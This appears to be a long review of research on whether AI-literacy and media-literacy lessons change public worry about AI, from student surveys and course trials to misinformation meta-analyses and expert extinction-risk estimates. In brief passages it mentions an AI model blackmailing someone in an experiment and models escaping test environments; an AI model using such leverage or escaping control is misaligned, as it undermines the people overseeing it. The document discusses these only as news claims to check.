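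People's willingness to use AI is therefore a poor measure of how much they fear it. If knowledge caused both differences, a course might make people less afraid of AI and less interested in using it.

Surveys of students also link higher AI literacy to lower anxiety about AI. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* reports that more literate students tended to be less anxious. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* reports the same pattern among trainee teachers, with lower anxiety in turn linked to fewer negative attitudes. But "AI anxiety" is a broad term. *The influence of college students’ AI literacy on perceived usefulness* lists four main sources: having to learn about AI, losing a job to it, "socio-technological blindness" (roughly, losing sight of the people behind the machines) and "AI configuration" (roughly, unease about humanlike machines). A student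 could therefore count as less anxious because she worries less about learning to use AI, whatever she thinks about the risk of extinction.

### Television and election misinformation

Yan, Morrow and colleagues studied news habits as well as knowledge in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (2025). In August 2023 they asked 1,000 Americans whether they were concerned that AI could spread misinformation during the 2024 presidential election, and 83 percent were. People who got news about AI from television were more likely to be concerned, especially if they were 65 or older. People who had used tools such as ChatGPT were about as likely to be concerned as people who hadn't.

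The researchers report an odds ratio of 1.47 for television. If 80 percent of people who don't get AI news from television were concerned, their odds of concern would be 4 to 1. Multiplying by 1.47 gives about 5.9 to 1, or 85 percent, for people who do. The difference is modest, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.03 to 2.11.

Yan and colleagues suggest that if fear mainly spreads through the media, better media literacy and more balanced reporting may be the right response. But they counted "don't know" answers as unconcerned, and these made up more than two-fifths of the unconcerned group. Someone who never sees news about AI is presumably more likely to have no opinion about it, so the link between watching the news and worrying about AI may partly be a link between watching the news and having any opinion.

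The study measured knowledge with a single question about the latest version of ChatGPT, which 21 percent answered correctly. Those who answered correctly seemed less concerned, with an odds ratio of 0.66, but the margin of error runs from 0.40 to 1.05, so the data are about as consistent with knowledge greatly reducing concern as with it having no effect.

### Which knowledge?

Harvard students who had studied AI were more concerned about extinction than those who hadn't. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) asked 273 undergraduates whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction. About 40 percent did. Agreement was more common among the 98 who had taken a computer science class on AI, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). When students described their biggest concerns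 in their own words, however, 44 answers were about job loss and nine were about extinction.

Among AI experts, whether knowledge goes with more or less worry depends on the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey of 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students, who were asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, including "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people). Among those who knew scalable oversight well, 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning.

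Critics of doom narratives can use this evidence to argue that the people who understand today's systems best are the calmest, and campaigners can use it to argue that the calm experts haven't read the arguments about AI risk. A course called "AI literacy" could teach how the systems work or what those arguments are, so its name gives little indication of whether it might raise or lower worry. The Elements of AI course, for example, teaches how the methods work and then describes the worst scenarios as science fiction.

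### Why the surveys cannot settle it

Suppose that 100 people are curious by temperament and 100 are anxious. On a five-point scale, the curious people all rate their worry about AI at 2 and the anxious people rate theirs at 4. Seventy of the curious people have studied AI, but only 30 of the anxious people have, because the subject upsets them. Studying AI hasn't changed anyone's level of worry, but the average is 2.6 among people who have studied it and 3.4 among people who haven't. A researcher who saw only those two averages might recommend a course on AI to reduce worry, even though it would have no effect.

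Harvard students who already feared extinction may have signed up for AI classes because of that fear. Careless answering could also produce a correlation. In one of the studies by Tully and colleagues, 42 percent of students failed a check of whether they were reading the questions, and failing it was correlated with their AI literacy scores.

Most of these researchers acknowledge the limits of their findings. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025), Longoni calls the literacy findings purely descriptive and adds that the tests measured knowledge of AI, not intelligence. The nursing and teaching surveys include similar warnings that raising literacy might not reduce anxiety.

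A survey can at least suggest how knowledge might affect worry. In the dataset *Scientific Literacy on the Perception of AI Risks*, JL-H (2025) argues that technological literacy affects perceived risk only indirectly, through people's personal stakes in the technology. This is plausible, since a translator who learns how language models work may realise that her job is at risk, while a plumber who learns the same facts may worry less.

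JL-H presents the result as a challenge to "linear" models, but an indirect effect can still be linear. In a non-linear relationship, a little knowledge might alarm people and a lot might reassure them, or the other way round. An afternoon workshop and a year's course could then have opposite effects, and a researcher who tested only one would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

### Feelings before and after a course

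Researchers who question the same people before and after a course avoid some of these problems. Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues did this in *Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence*, with a free online course that ran from April to June 2025, mainly for people in Cyprus and Greece. Learners watched short lectures on topics such as machine learning, language technology and trustworthy AI, and assessed applications they used every day.

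People who finished the course rated their own AI literacy higher than before. Their positive attitudes towards AI rose from 3.79 to 3.87 on a five-point scale, an increase of 2 percent of the scale's range. Their negative attitudes hardly changed, going from 2.73 to 2.76. Only one negative statement clearly gained support, that organisations use AI unethically, which is not surprising after a unit on bias and discrimination. More people also agreed that they shiver with discomfort at the thought of AI's future uses, but that rise was small enough to be due to chance.

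The learners were not typical of the public. About 72 percent of those who finished had a master's degree, and only 169 of the 343 people who registered finished. Still, the course seems to have made its learners a little more enthusiastic about AI without making them less worried, which counts against the expectation that a general course will calm people down.

*We Are AI* (2025) describes another course for the public, with a similar result. Participants in one group were concerned at the start and those in another were curious and excited, and these feelings stayed fairly consistent after the course.

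Smaller studies have found changes in both directions. *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023) reports a pilot lesson in which about 20 pupils practised writing instructions for ChatGPT. Afterwards they saw AI as less of a threat, and their average agreement that it was causing job losses fell from 4.6 to 3.3. But their average agreement that AI will not replace workers stayed at 3.46, which is hard to reconcile with that fall. In interviews for *SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* (2025), one student said that "understanding it has made me fear it less". Much of the fear in those interviews was about careers.

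*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom exercise in which students worked through forms for judging the likely effects of an AI system. Among 12 students who used an American government form, average concern about generative AI rose from 4.08 to 4.50. Five students became more concerned and one became less concerned. If each of those six had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than one time in five.

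These groups are too small to show much, but the differences are plausible. Pupils felt less threatened after a lesson spent getting ChatGPT to do what they wanted, and students felt more concerned after one spent looking for harms. Any effect on worry probably depends on what the teacher covers.

### General distrust and selective caution

Trials with comparison groups have mostly tested whether a lesson helps people decide when to follow an AI's advice, rather than whether it changes how much they worry about AI. A lesson can fail at this even if it makes people more careful. Suppose a chatbot gives a participant ten correct answers and ten wrong ones, and before the lesson she follows eight of the correct answers and five of the wrong ones. If she follows eight correct answers and three wrong ones after the lesson, she has learned selective caution. If she instead follows six correct answers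 and three wrong ones, she has only become more distrustful in general, avoiding two mistakes but missing two pieces of good advice.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Puppart and Aru randomly assigned pupils in their last year of high school to a control group or to read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. The pupils then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Overall, they followed 52.1 percent of the wrong recommendations. Pupils who read the text did not follow significantly fewer wrong recommendations than the control group, but they ignored more of the correct ones.

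Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, had better results with health questions. They recruited Australian adults who had used ChatGPT in the past six months and had no university education. They randomly assigned each person to see an animation of three minutes and 40 seconds about asking ChatGPT health questions, a set of images with the same content, or a government poster about healthy eating.

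Everyone then said how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions. These ranged from lower-risk requests for general knowledge, such as what gout is, to higher-risk requests for personal advice, such as whether an uncle with gout should take a particular drug.

| Average score | Animation | Images | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1–5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
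| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0–5) | 4.13 | 3.70 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The group sizes in the abstract (191, 203 and 205) add up to 599, but the researchers analysed 592 people. The control group most likely had 198 members, since the participant table lists 81 men, 116 women and one person of another gender in that group. The error does not affect the results.

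People who saw the animation said they were less willing than before to ask ChatGPT the risky questions, but just as willing to ask the safe ones. Their overall trust in ChatGPT fell by about 0.6 points, which looks more like general distrust than selective caution. If the researchers had asked only about trust, they could not have known that people were still happy to use ChatGPT for simple questions.

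The two lessons probably had different results because the tasks were different. The animation showed people which kinds of question were risky, so they could recognise one before typing it. But knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes doesn't help a pupil tell whether a particular answer to a maths puzzle is wrong. A pupil who can't solve the puzzle alone can only become more suspicious of every answer.

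The health trial was also the easier test, because Ayre and colleagues measured intentions a few minutes after telling people what to avoid, while Puppart and Aru recorded what pupils did with actual advice. Rules about risky questions go out of date, too. The animation's messages reflected what ChatGPT could do between November 2023 and May 2024, and Ayre and colleagues note that it can now draw on real sources. People who remember an old list of weaknesses may avoid advice that has become reliable.

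A claim that AI will destroy humanity is more like the maths puzzle than the health question. Readers can't tell whether it is true from the kind of claim it is, and a lesson on how chatbots go wrong would not help them much.

### Practice and warnings

A longer lesson with practice may do better than a text. For *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues ran a two-hour workshop in a French school for pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models work and fail, then practised judging answers and improving their questions. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot, and half of the suggestions left out important information.

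Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5 percent of the poor suggestions, compared with 66.7 percent in the control group. For good suggestions the figures were 74.4 and 79.2 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. After using a poor suggestion, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the control group. The workshop pupils also got slightly better marks.

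The evidence that the workshop made pupils selectively cautious is weaker than those figures suggest. The workshop cut acceptance of poor suggestions by 15 points and of good ones by five, but the difference between these effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.228). A separate result does support selective caution, because workshop pupils' judgements of whether an answer was correct depended more on the quality of the question, as they should. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The final comparison was between groups of 76 and 40 pupils.

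Pupils' self-ratings on a questionnaire about AI did not reliably predict how they behaved. This is a reason to be careful with courses that measure success by whether learners say they understand AI better.

Simple warnings seem to make people more distrustful in general. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on health information, messages about the risks of language models lowered every kind of trust measured. People thought the models were less competent and less well-meaning, and were less willing to rely on them, share personal information with them or follow their advice. Whether that was an improvement depends on how good the advice was.

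### Explainers from newsrooms

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues want journalists to explain how AI works. Trusting News, an American organisation that helps journalists earn their audiences' trust, has tested such explainers. Its *AI literacy content builds trust and engagement across audiences* reports answers from 2,314 people, 2,039 from an online panel and the rest from the audiences of ten newsrooms. Each panel member saw one of three short explainers: what AI can and can't do, how to spot AI content, or how to protect family and friends from AI dangers.

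Ninety-three percent of the panel found the explainer useful, although 59 percent said they already knew most of it. Forty-eight percent said they trusted the news organisation more after seeing it, with 38 percent saying so for the explainer about what AI can do and 54 percent for the one about protecting family from its dangers. If those answers are accurate, newsrooms have a reason to prefer more worrying explainers.

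These answers may not be accurate, because Trusting News asked people directly whether their trust had changed, the kind of question that Graham and Coppock found unreliable. Every group also saw an explainer, so there was no control group. The researchers asked whether people were more concerned or excited about AI, and 38 percent were more concerned. A single measurement can't show whether the explainers changed anything, but the researchers could learn something by asking everyone this question *after* the explainer and comparing the three groups.

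### What the researchers measured

| Study | Teaching | Comparison | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Text about ChatGPT | Random control group | Following correct and wrong advice |
| Ayre and colleagues | Animation or images | Random control group | Intentions, knowledge, trust in ChatGPT |
| Clerc and colleagues | Two-hour workshop | Other classes, not random | Use of a chatbot, marks |
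| *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* | Risk messages | People who saw no message | Trust in language models |
| Trusting News | One short explainer | Other explainers only | Usefulness, trust in the newsroom |
| Kasinidou and colleagues | Eight-unit online course | Same people before | Self-rated literacy, general attitudes |
| *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* | Lesson with ChatGPT | Same pupils before | Threat to jobs and identity |
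| *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* | Exercise with official forms | Same students before | Excitement and concern |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | Short reading, for AI experts | Random, including an unrelated article | Beliefs about catastrophic risk |

Only the last study measured belief in catastrophic risk, and its participants already worked on or studied AI. Each expert read one of four randomly assigned texts. One was by Stuart Russell, one was by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one was a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with several statements, including one that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated.

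The experts' concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different texts had similar effects. The paper suggests this may be because experts hold firm worldviews and may be defensive. A simpler explanation is that the sample was too small, since only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, a comparison of two texts would have a good chance of detecting only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale, and a short reading is unlikely to move an expert that far.

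### A course nobody has tested

The Elements of AI course would be an obvious place to look for an effect on the public, but no published evaluation seems to have measured learners' estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe before and after its last chapter. Nor does anyone seem to have published such estimates for a university course on AI safety. The closest evidence is Kestin and Soares's survey, in which estimates rose after an hour with a campaigner, by about as much among academics as among others.

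More trials of AI literacy are coming, but they may not test whether it changes worry about AI. *Translating AI literacy into public participation in AI policy*, a survey experiment with 2,000 American adults, tests whether literacy makes people more likely to take part in AI policy. People might take part because they are worried or hopeful.

A useful trial would compare three courses of the same length: one on how AI systems work, one on the arguments for and against existential risk from AI, and one on an unrelated subject such as nutrition. The first two might well push people in opposite directions. Researchers would assign applicants to the courses at random. Two months later, they would ask everybody for an estimate of the risk and test them on factual questions with agreed answers.

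Researchers running a randomized trial of an AI course would also have to survey the people who dropped out. About half of those who registered for the course in Cyprus and Greece didn't finish. Learners whom a course upsets or bores may be the first to leave, so comparing only those who stay would undo the random assignment. But including dropouts dilutes the measured effect. If half dropped out and kept their old views, the average change would be half as large as the change among those who finished, and researchers would need about four times as many people to detect it.

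## What media literacy lessons do to belief in true and false news

Media literacy lessons usually make people less likely to believe false news, but many also make them a little less likely to believe true news. Researchers disagree about how often the lessons make people better at telling the two apart. No published trial seems to have measured how these lessons affect beliefs about an AI catastrophe. The usual way of scoring these trials also would not work for a forecast.

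### What the lessons contain

Some lessons teach people to check sources by asking who published a story and on what evidence, so that they stop trusting a page just because it looks professional. Others teach lateral reading, which means leaving the page to find out what other sites say about its publisher, as professional fact-checkers do. A dishonest publisher controls its own site but not what others write about it.

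Lessons on manipulation describe common tricks, such as frightening language, scapegoating and false choices between two options. Teachers hope that people who can name a trick will find it easier to resist.

Inoculation, a form of "prebunking", is modelled on vaccination. The teacher warns people that somebody may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example of the trick and explains what is wrong with it. In the online game *Bad News*, players use the tricks themselves to gain followers. According to *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, inoculation differs from literacy training because it creates a sense of threat, and people prepare a defence only once they realise that somebody could change their minds. An inoculation campaign against doom narratives would therefore first have to make people worry that the narratives could sway them.

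Most of the lessons researchers have tested teach only how to detect misinformation. In *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis*, Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 80 experiments and found that this was the case in 66. In another 13, the lessons also covered how misinformation affects people and society.

### Discernment and blanket scepticism

Suppose that before a lesson, people believe 70 percent of true headlines and 40 percent of false ones, so that the gap between the two, their discernment, is 30 points. Here are the results of two invented lessons:

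| | Belief in true headlines | Belief in false headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| After lesson A | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| After lesson B | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

Lesson B produced blanket scepticism, meaning that people believed less of everything and were no better at telling true from false. A researcher who asked only about false headlines would have thought the two lessons equally good.

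Lesson B could do real harm because most people see far more true news than false. If 95 of the next 100 stories a person reads are true, she will, on average, wrongly reject about ten more true stories than she would have without the lesson, and believe 0.5 fewer false ones.

*A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* explains why this might happen. People normally assume that others are telling the truth. People whom experimenters made suspicious of a message's sender got better at spotting false messages and worse at recognising true ones.

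Discernment can also rise when readers get no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Suppose a reader finds some headlines more plausible than others and believes every headline above a certain bar. If her bar is very low, she might believe 95 percent of true headlines and 80 percent of false ones, a gap of 15 points. If she raises the bar, she might believe 66 percent of the true ones and 34 percent of the false ones (assuming that plausibility follows two bell curves of equal width, one for true headlines and one for false). Her discernment has more than doubled, to 32 points, although each headline seems just as plausible to her as before.

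Altay and Pfänder, in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation*, criticise simple discernment scores for this reason. The alternative is signal detection theory, which separately estimates how well people tell true news from false and how readily they accept news as true.

### Facebook's ten tips

In 2017, Facebook showed users in 14 countries a set of tips for spotting false news. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess et al., 2020) tested the tips on 4,907 Americans just after the 2018 midterm elections. Randomly chosen participants saw all ten tips, and then everyone rated the accuracy of real headlines.

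The tips reduced the share of people who thought a false headline was accurate from 32 to 24 percent. For mainstream headlines, the share fell from 57 to 55 percent. Discernment, the gap between the two shares, therefore rose from 25 to 31 points. One sentence in the article describes the mainstream figures as disbelief, but the chart's caption and the other results show that they are belief.

Guess and colleagues report a 26.5 percent improvement, but the absolute change was small. The gap between accuracy ratings for mainstream and false headlines widened by 0.146 points on a four-point scale, which implies a starting gap of only about 0.55 points.

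About three weeks later, a third of that improvement remained. Belief in mainstream news was still two points lower with the tips (57 percent, versus 59 percent without them), but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The tips had no measurable effect on how often people visited false news sites.

In India, the results depended on who took part. Among 3,273 people surveyed online, three-quarters of them graduates, six similar tips reduced belief in false headlines from 49 to 44 percent and in mainstream ones from 63 to 60 percent. That improvement had disappeared by the second survey, a few weeks later. Among 3,744 people interviewed face to face in a mostly rural area, where only 11 percent used WhatsApp, the tips had no detectable effect.

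Guess and colleagues also used records of which news sites Americans visit to estimate whether the tips would do more harm than good in ordinary life. They calculated that people would judge 64.6 percent of stories correctly with the tips and 62.9 percent without them. The tips did little harm in this calculation because Americans get most of their news from prominent outlets, which the tips did not lead them to doubt.

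### When true claims lose credibility

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) reported less encouraging results in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, a later survey of 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. (Emma Hoes also ran the headline experiments on AI risk with Gilardi.) Participants saw realistic social media posts containing a fact-check, literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, and then rated true and false claims. The study used two versions of each type of post and included a control group.

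One version of the literacy tips covered how to spot false news, and the other how to spot biased news. The table compares each with the control group. In Hong Kong, none of the posts had a statistically significant effect.

| Tips | Country | Belief in false claims | Belief in true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting false news | United States | Fell | No clear change |
| | Poland | No clear change | No clear change |
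| Spotting biased news | United States | No clear change | Fell (p = 0.05) |
| | Poland | No clear change | Fell |

Neither version improved discernment in any country. Only the fact-checks did, and only in the United States. According to the abstract, every intervention reduced belief in both false and true information, but the detailed results are more mixed.

The tips on bias matter most for the debate about AI because they encouraged people to think about the assumptions and motives behind a news story, as Weiss-Blatt wants readers to do with AI warnings. These tips led people to doubt true claims and did not make them better at rejecting false ones. Hoes and colleagues had expected the tips to make people less sceptical of true claims than the standard tips would.

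This was a weak test of the advice, though, because participants saw only short posts and more than a third failed a check on whether they had noticed what the posts were about. When Hoes and colleagues questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, including the harmful ones.

Results from other trials are mixed. In *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, literacy tips made American adults more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. But in *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, a Hungarian trial, people believed false political news less after four weeks (by 0.27 standard deviations) and believed true news as much as before. The Hungarian evidence on discernment is less clear. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.014), but the Bayes factor was 0.24, meaning the data were about four times as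 likely if there was no improvement as if there was one.

### What the reviews add up to

*Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024) pooled 49 experiments with a total of 81,155 participants. On average, the lessons reduced belief in misinformation by 0.27 standard deviations and improved discernment by 0.76.

The second figure looks too high. Guess and colleagues compared their American trial with other randomised trials of media literacy and found that its effect on false headlines, 0.20 standard deviations, was the largest to date. Researchers may also leave unsuccessful trials unpublished. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, raises this possibility about health literacy.

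Droog and colleagues counted results instead of averaging them. Lessons made people better at judging misinformation in 40 cases and had no significant effect in 11. They made people worse at judging true information in ten cases, better in two and no different in seven. Discernment improved in nine of 11 cases. Counting gives a trial with 50 people the same weight as one with 5,000, and few of the researchers measured discernment.

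The evidence on inoculation is just as disputed. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* combined 40 studies and found that inoculation lowered the perceived credibility of misleading content by 0.35 standard deviations. But the paper did not examine true content, so the result could reflect either better judgement or more scepticism of all content.

Two groups used signal detection theory and reached opposite conclusions. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more sceptical overall. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* analysed 30 experiments with 30,530 participants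 and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more sceptical overall but no better at telling true news from false. Paying people for correct answers did make them better at it.

The two analyses cover different sets of experiments, which may explain some of the disagreement. One of Simchon's co-authors, Sander van der Linden, also helped create *Bad News*, which is a reason to look for independent tests. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that the game helped people distinguish true from false Indian headlines. *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) disputes the methods of another much-cited meta-analysis of inoculation.

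Lessons may have little room to improve people's ability to tell true news from false. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 194,438 people in 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations, and were slightly more likely to doubt true stories than to believe false ones. Many people may therefore need more trust in reliable news at least as much as they need more suspicion of false news. However, fact-checkers had already caught the false stories used, and subtler ones may be harder to spot.

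### Longer courses, and who takes them

Most of these lessons lasted minutes. The best evidence that media literacy can work comes from a much longer course. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with about 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages in Bihar, India's poorest state. Over 14 weeks, pupils in half the villages attended four 90-minute classes on health misinformation, with homework. They learned about bias, checked sources and acted out conversations with relatives who shared false stories. Pupils in the other villages took classes in conversational English.

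The course improved pupils' discernment by 0.32 standard deviations. Four months later, the researchers telephoned a random sample of 2,059 pupils and found an effect of 0.26. These pupils were also 0.31 standard deviations better at judging political news, although the course had used only health examples. Their parents' discernment had improved too.

A Swedish study, *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* (Nygren and Efimova, 2025), found no such lasting benefit. Some classes played *Bad News* for about half an hour, others practised fact-checking, and both groups then had a discussion. Three months later, neither group was significantly better at judging news than classes that had done neither activity.

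The Swedish result doesn't contradict the Indian one. Nygren and Efimova calculated that with 1,000 pupils they could detect an effect of about 0.33 standard deviations, but only 459 completed both surveys, so they could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in Bihar. The Swedish lessons were also much shorter. Huang and colleagues found that several sessions worked better than one, although Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024) concludes that intensive lessons are not necessarily better than brief ones.

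People who score well on a test after a media literacy lesson may not act differently online, where nobody reminds them to use what they learned. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed people a 90-second inoculation video about emotional manipulation while they scrolled through a simulated feed. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of artificial posts written to test that one trick. It made no clear difference when the researchers used real posts or added artificial posts with other tricks.

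People who take part may also be the ones most likely to benefit. The pupils in Bihar had all said they were interested in a free government course. Lee, Moore and Hancock (2024), in *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Communities of Color*, tested lessons on two groups of Americans. People recruited through community organisations got better at identifying true and false news, but those recruited by a survey company did not. The study of the community recruits wasn't fully randomised, so their enthusiasm is only one possible explanation for the difference.

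Adults are particularly hard to reach, and a Stanford Social Innovation Review article about the Bihar trial describes teaching people who have left school as an unsolved problem. Governments have tried advertising instead. Australia's electoral commission, for example, urged citizens to "stop and consider" whether news was true, according to *The Potential for Media Literacy* (2025). Such advertising may reach millions of people, but it resembles Facebook's tips much more than a 14-week course.

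### Would the results carry over to doom narratives?

Researchers can calculate discernment only if they know which items are true, and nobody can yet know whether "AI will cause human extinction this century" is true. A researcher who puts it among the false headlines has assumed the answer to the disputed question.

Suppose a lesson reduces belief in this forecast from 40 to 30 percent, while belief in ordinary true headlines stays at 70 percent and belief in ordinary false ones stays at 20 percent. A researcher who expects the forecast to prove false would compare it with the true headlines and find that discernment rose from 30 points to 40. A researcher who expects it to come true would compare it with the false headlines and find, from the same data, that discernment fell from 20 points to 10.

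Many lessons also rely on cues that don't show whether a forecast is right. Facebook, for example, advised readers that "If shocking claims in the headline sound unbelievable, they probably are." Any forecast of catastrophe is shocking, including a correct one. In January 2020, a headline predicting that most of the world's schools would soon close would have failed this test, even though the prediction would have been correct. The advice is sensible for miracle cures, and *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect* (Chen and Chiu, 2026) found that inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people detect false health messages written by AI.

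Guess and colleagues found that the tips reduced Americans' belief most for headlines that people already considered implausible. After reading the tips, someone who finds an AI catastrophe far-fetched would probably doubt a warning more, while someone who finds it plausible might hardly change their mind. The tips could therefore widen the disagreement without making anyone's estimate more accurate.

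Checking sources works better, but it can show that a warning is genuine without showing whether it is right. A reader who looks up the one-sentence statement on extinction will find that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, that other respected scientists reject it, and that expert forecasts vary widely. Searching can also backfire. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* found that people who looked up false stories sometimes believed them more. Nygren and Efimova note that lateral reading can mislead pupils who know too little about a subject to recognise a good source.

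A lesson that changes how people judge headlines may not change what they believe about the subject. Droog and colleagues found three tests of whether general media literacy lessons affected beliefs about the topic of the misinformation, and none showed a significant effect. People can recognise that a story is false and still be influenced by it. For example, a reader might learn that a story about rogue AI was invented and remain just as worried about AI.

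The pupils in Bihar are the best counterexample, because they applied lessons about health to political news. Some general habits can clearly carry over to a new subject. But the political stories were true or false in the same way as the health stories, so the pupils were doing the same task with different material. Judging a forecast also requires estimating how likely something is, which the pupils did not have to do.

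### What a lesson could still teach

People can check many of the claims in news about AI catastrophe. A lesson could start by distinguishing reports, such as "An AI model escaped its test environment," from forecasts, such as "AI models will escape human control." A teacher could adapt the Bihar course's exercise on telling facts from opinions.

Pupils could also compare headlines with the original documents. They would find that the pause letter did not ask for an end to all AI research and that Anthropic's blackmail experiment was a simulation. It would be false to claim that the model had blackmailed a real person or that no AI model has ever broken out of a test environment.

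A lesson on motives should cover both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, the heads of AI companies may benefit from making their products sound powerful, and the donors behind Build American AI want lighter regulation. Pupils should also learn that a person with something to gain can be right. Otherwise they may come to doubt more true claims, as the people who read the tips on bias did.

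Researchers could test such a lesson with equal numbers of alarming and reassuring claims, half of them true. Here are invented results for two lessons:

| Claims | Belief before | After lesson C | After lesson D |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and alarming | 60% | 65% | 45% |
| False and alarming | 50% | 35% | 35% |
| True and reassuring | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| False and reassuring | 50% | 35% | 60% |

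Both lessons reduce belief in false alarming claims by 15 points, but only lesson C improves discernment. Lesson D makes people believe reassuring claims more and alarming ones less, whether or not they are true. A researcher who asked only about false alarming claims would miss this difference and call both lessons a success.

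## Experts, forecasters and citizens' panels who argue at length

Experts disagree enormously about existential risk from AI, so it is hard to use their beliefs to judge whether a lesson has made other people's more accurate. Nobody can yet check the beliefs against outcomes either. In two projects, informed people argued about the risk for weeks or months and ended up nearly as far apart as they began.

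### What AI researchers believe

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace and colleagues emailed 18,459 working addresses in October 2023 and received 2,778 replies. Most respondents answered one of three questions about the probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

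| Cause named in the question | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more probable than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median estimate was twice as high among the researchers whose question mentioned loss of control, perhaps because a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year deadline should have lowered the estimates, but the median stayed the same.

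The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the answers to the first question in the table and found that the middle 90 percent ranged from 0 to 70 percent. A campaigner who says that experts put the risk at 5 percent is quoting the median answer from a group with no common view.

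Grace and colleagues also asked 671 of the researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55 percent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", a result that critics of doom narratives could fairly quote. But between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10 percent or more. A researcher can believe that the public fears the wrong things and still think the danger is serious, so correcting the misunderstandings might not remove the reason to worry.

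The researchers who had thought most about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, though they may have thought about it because they were already worried. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI but are not known to have any special skill at forecasting.

### Newer estimates

Individual researchers have given much higher figures. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites a statement in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The two figures are not comparable because only Williams's has a time limit.

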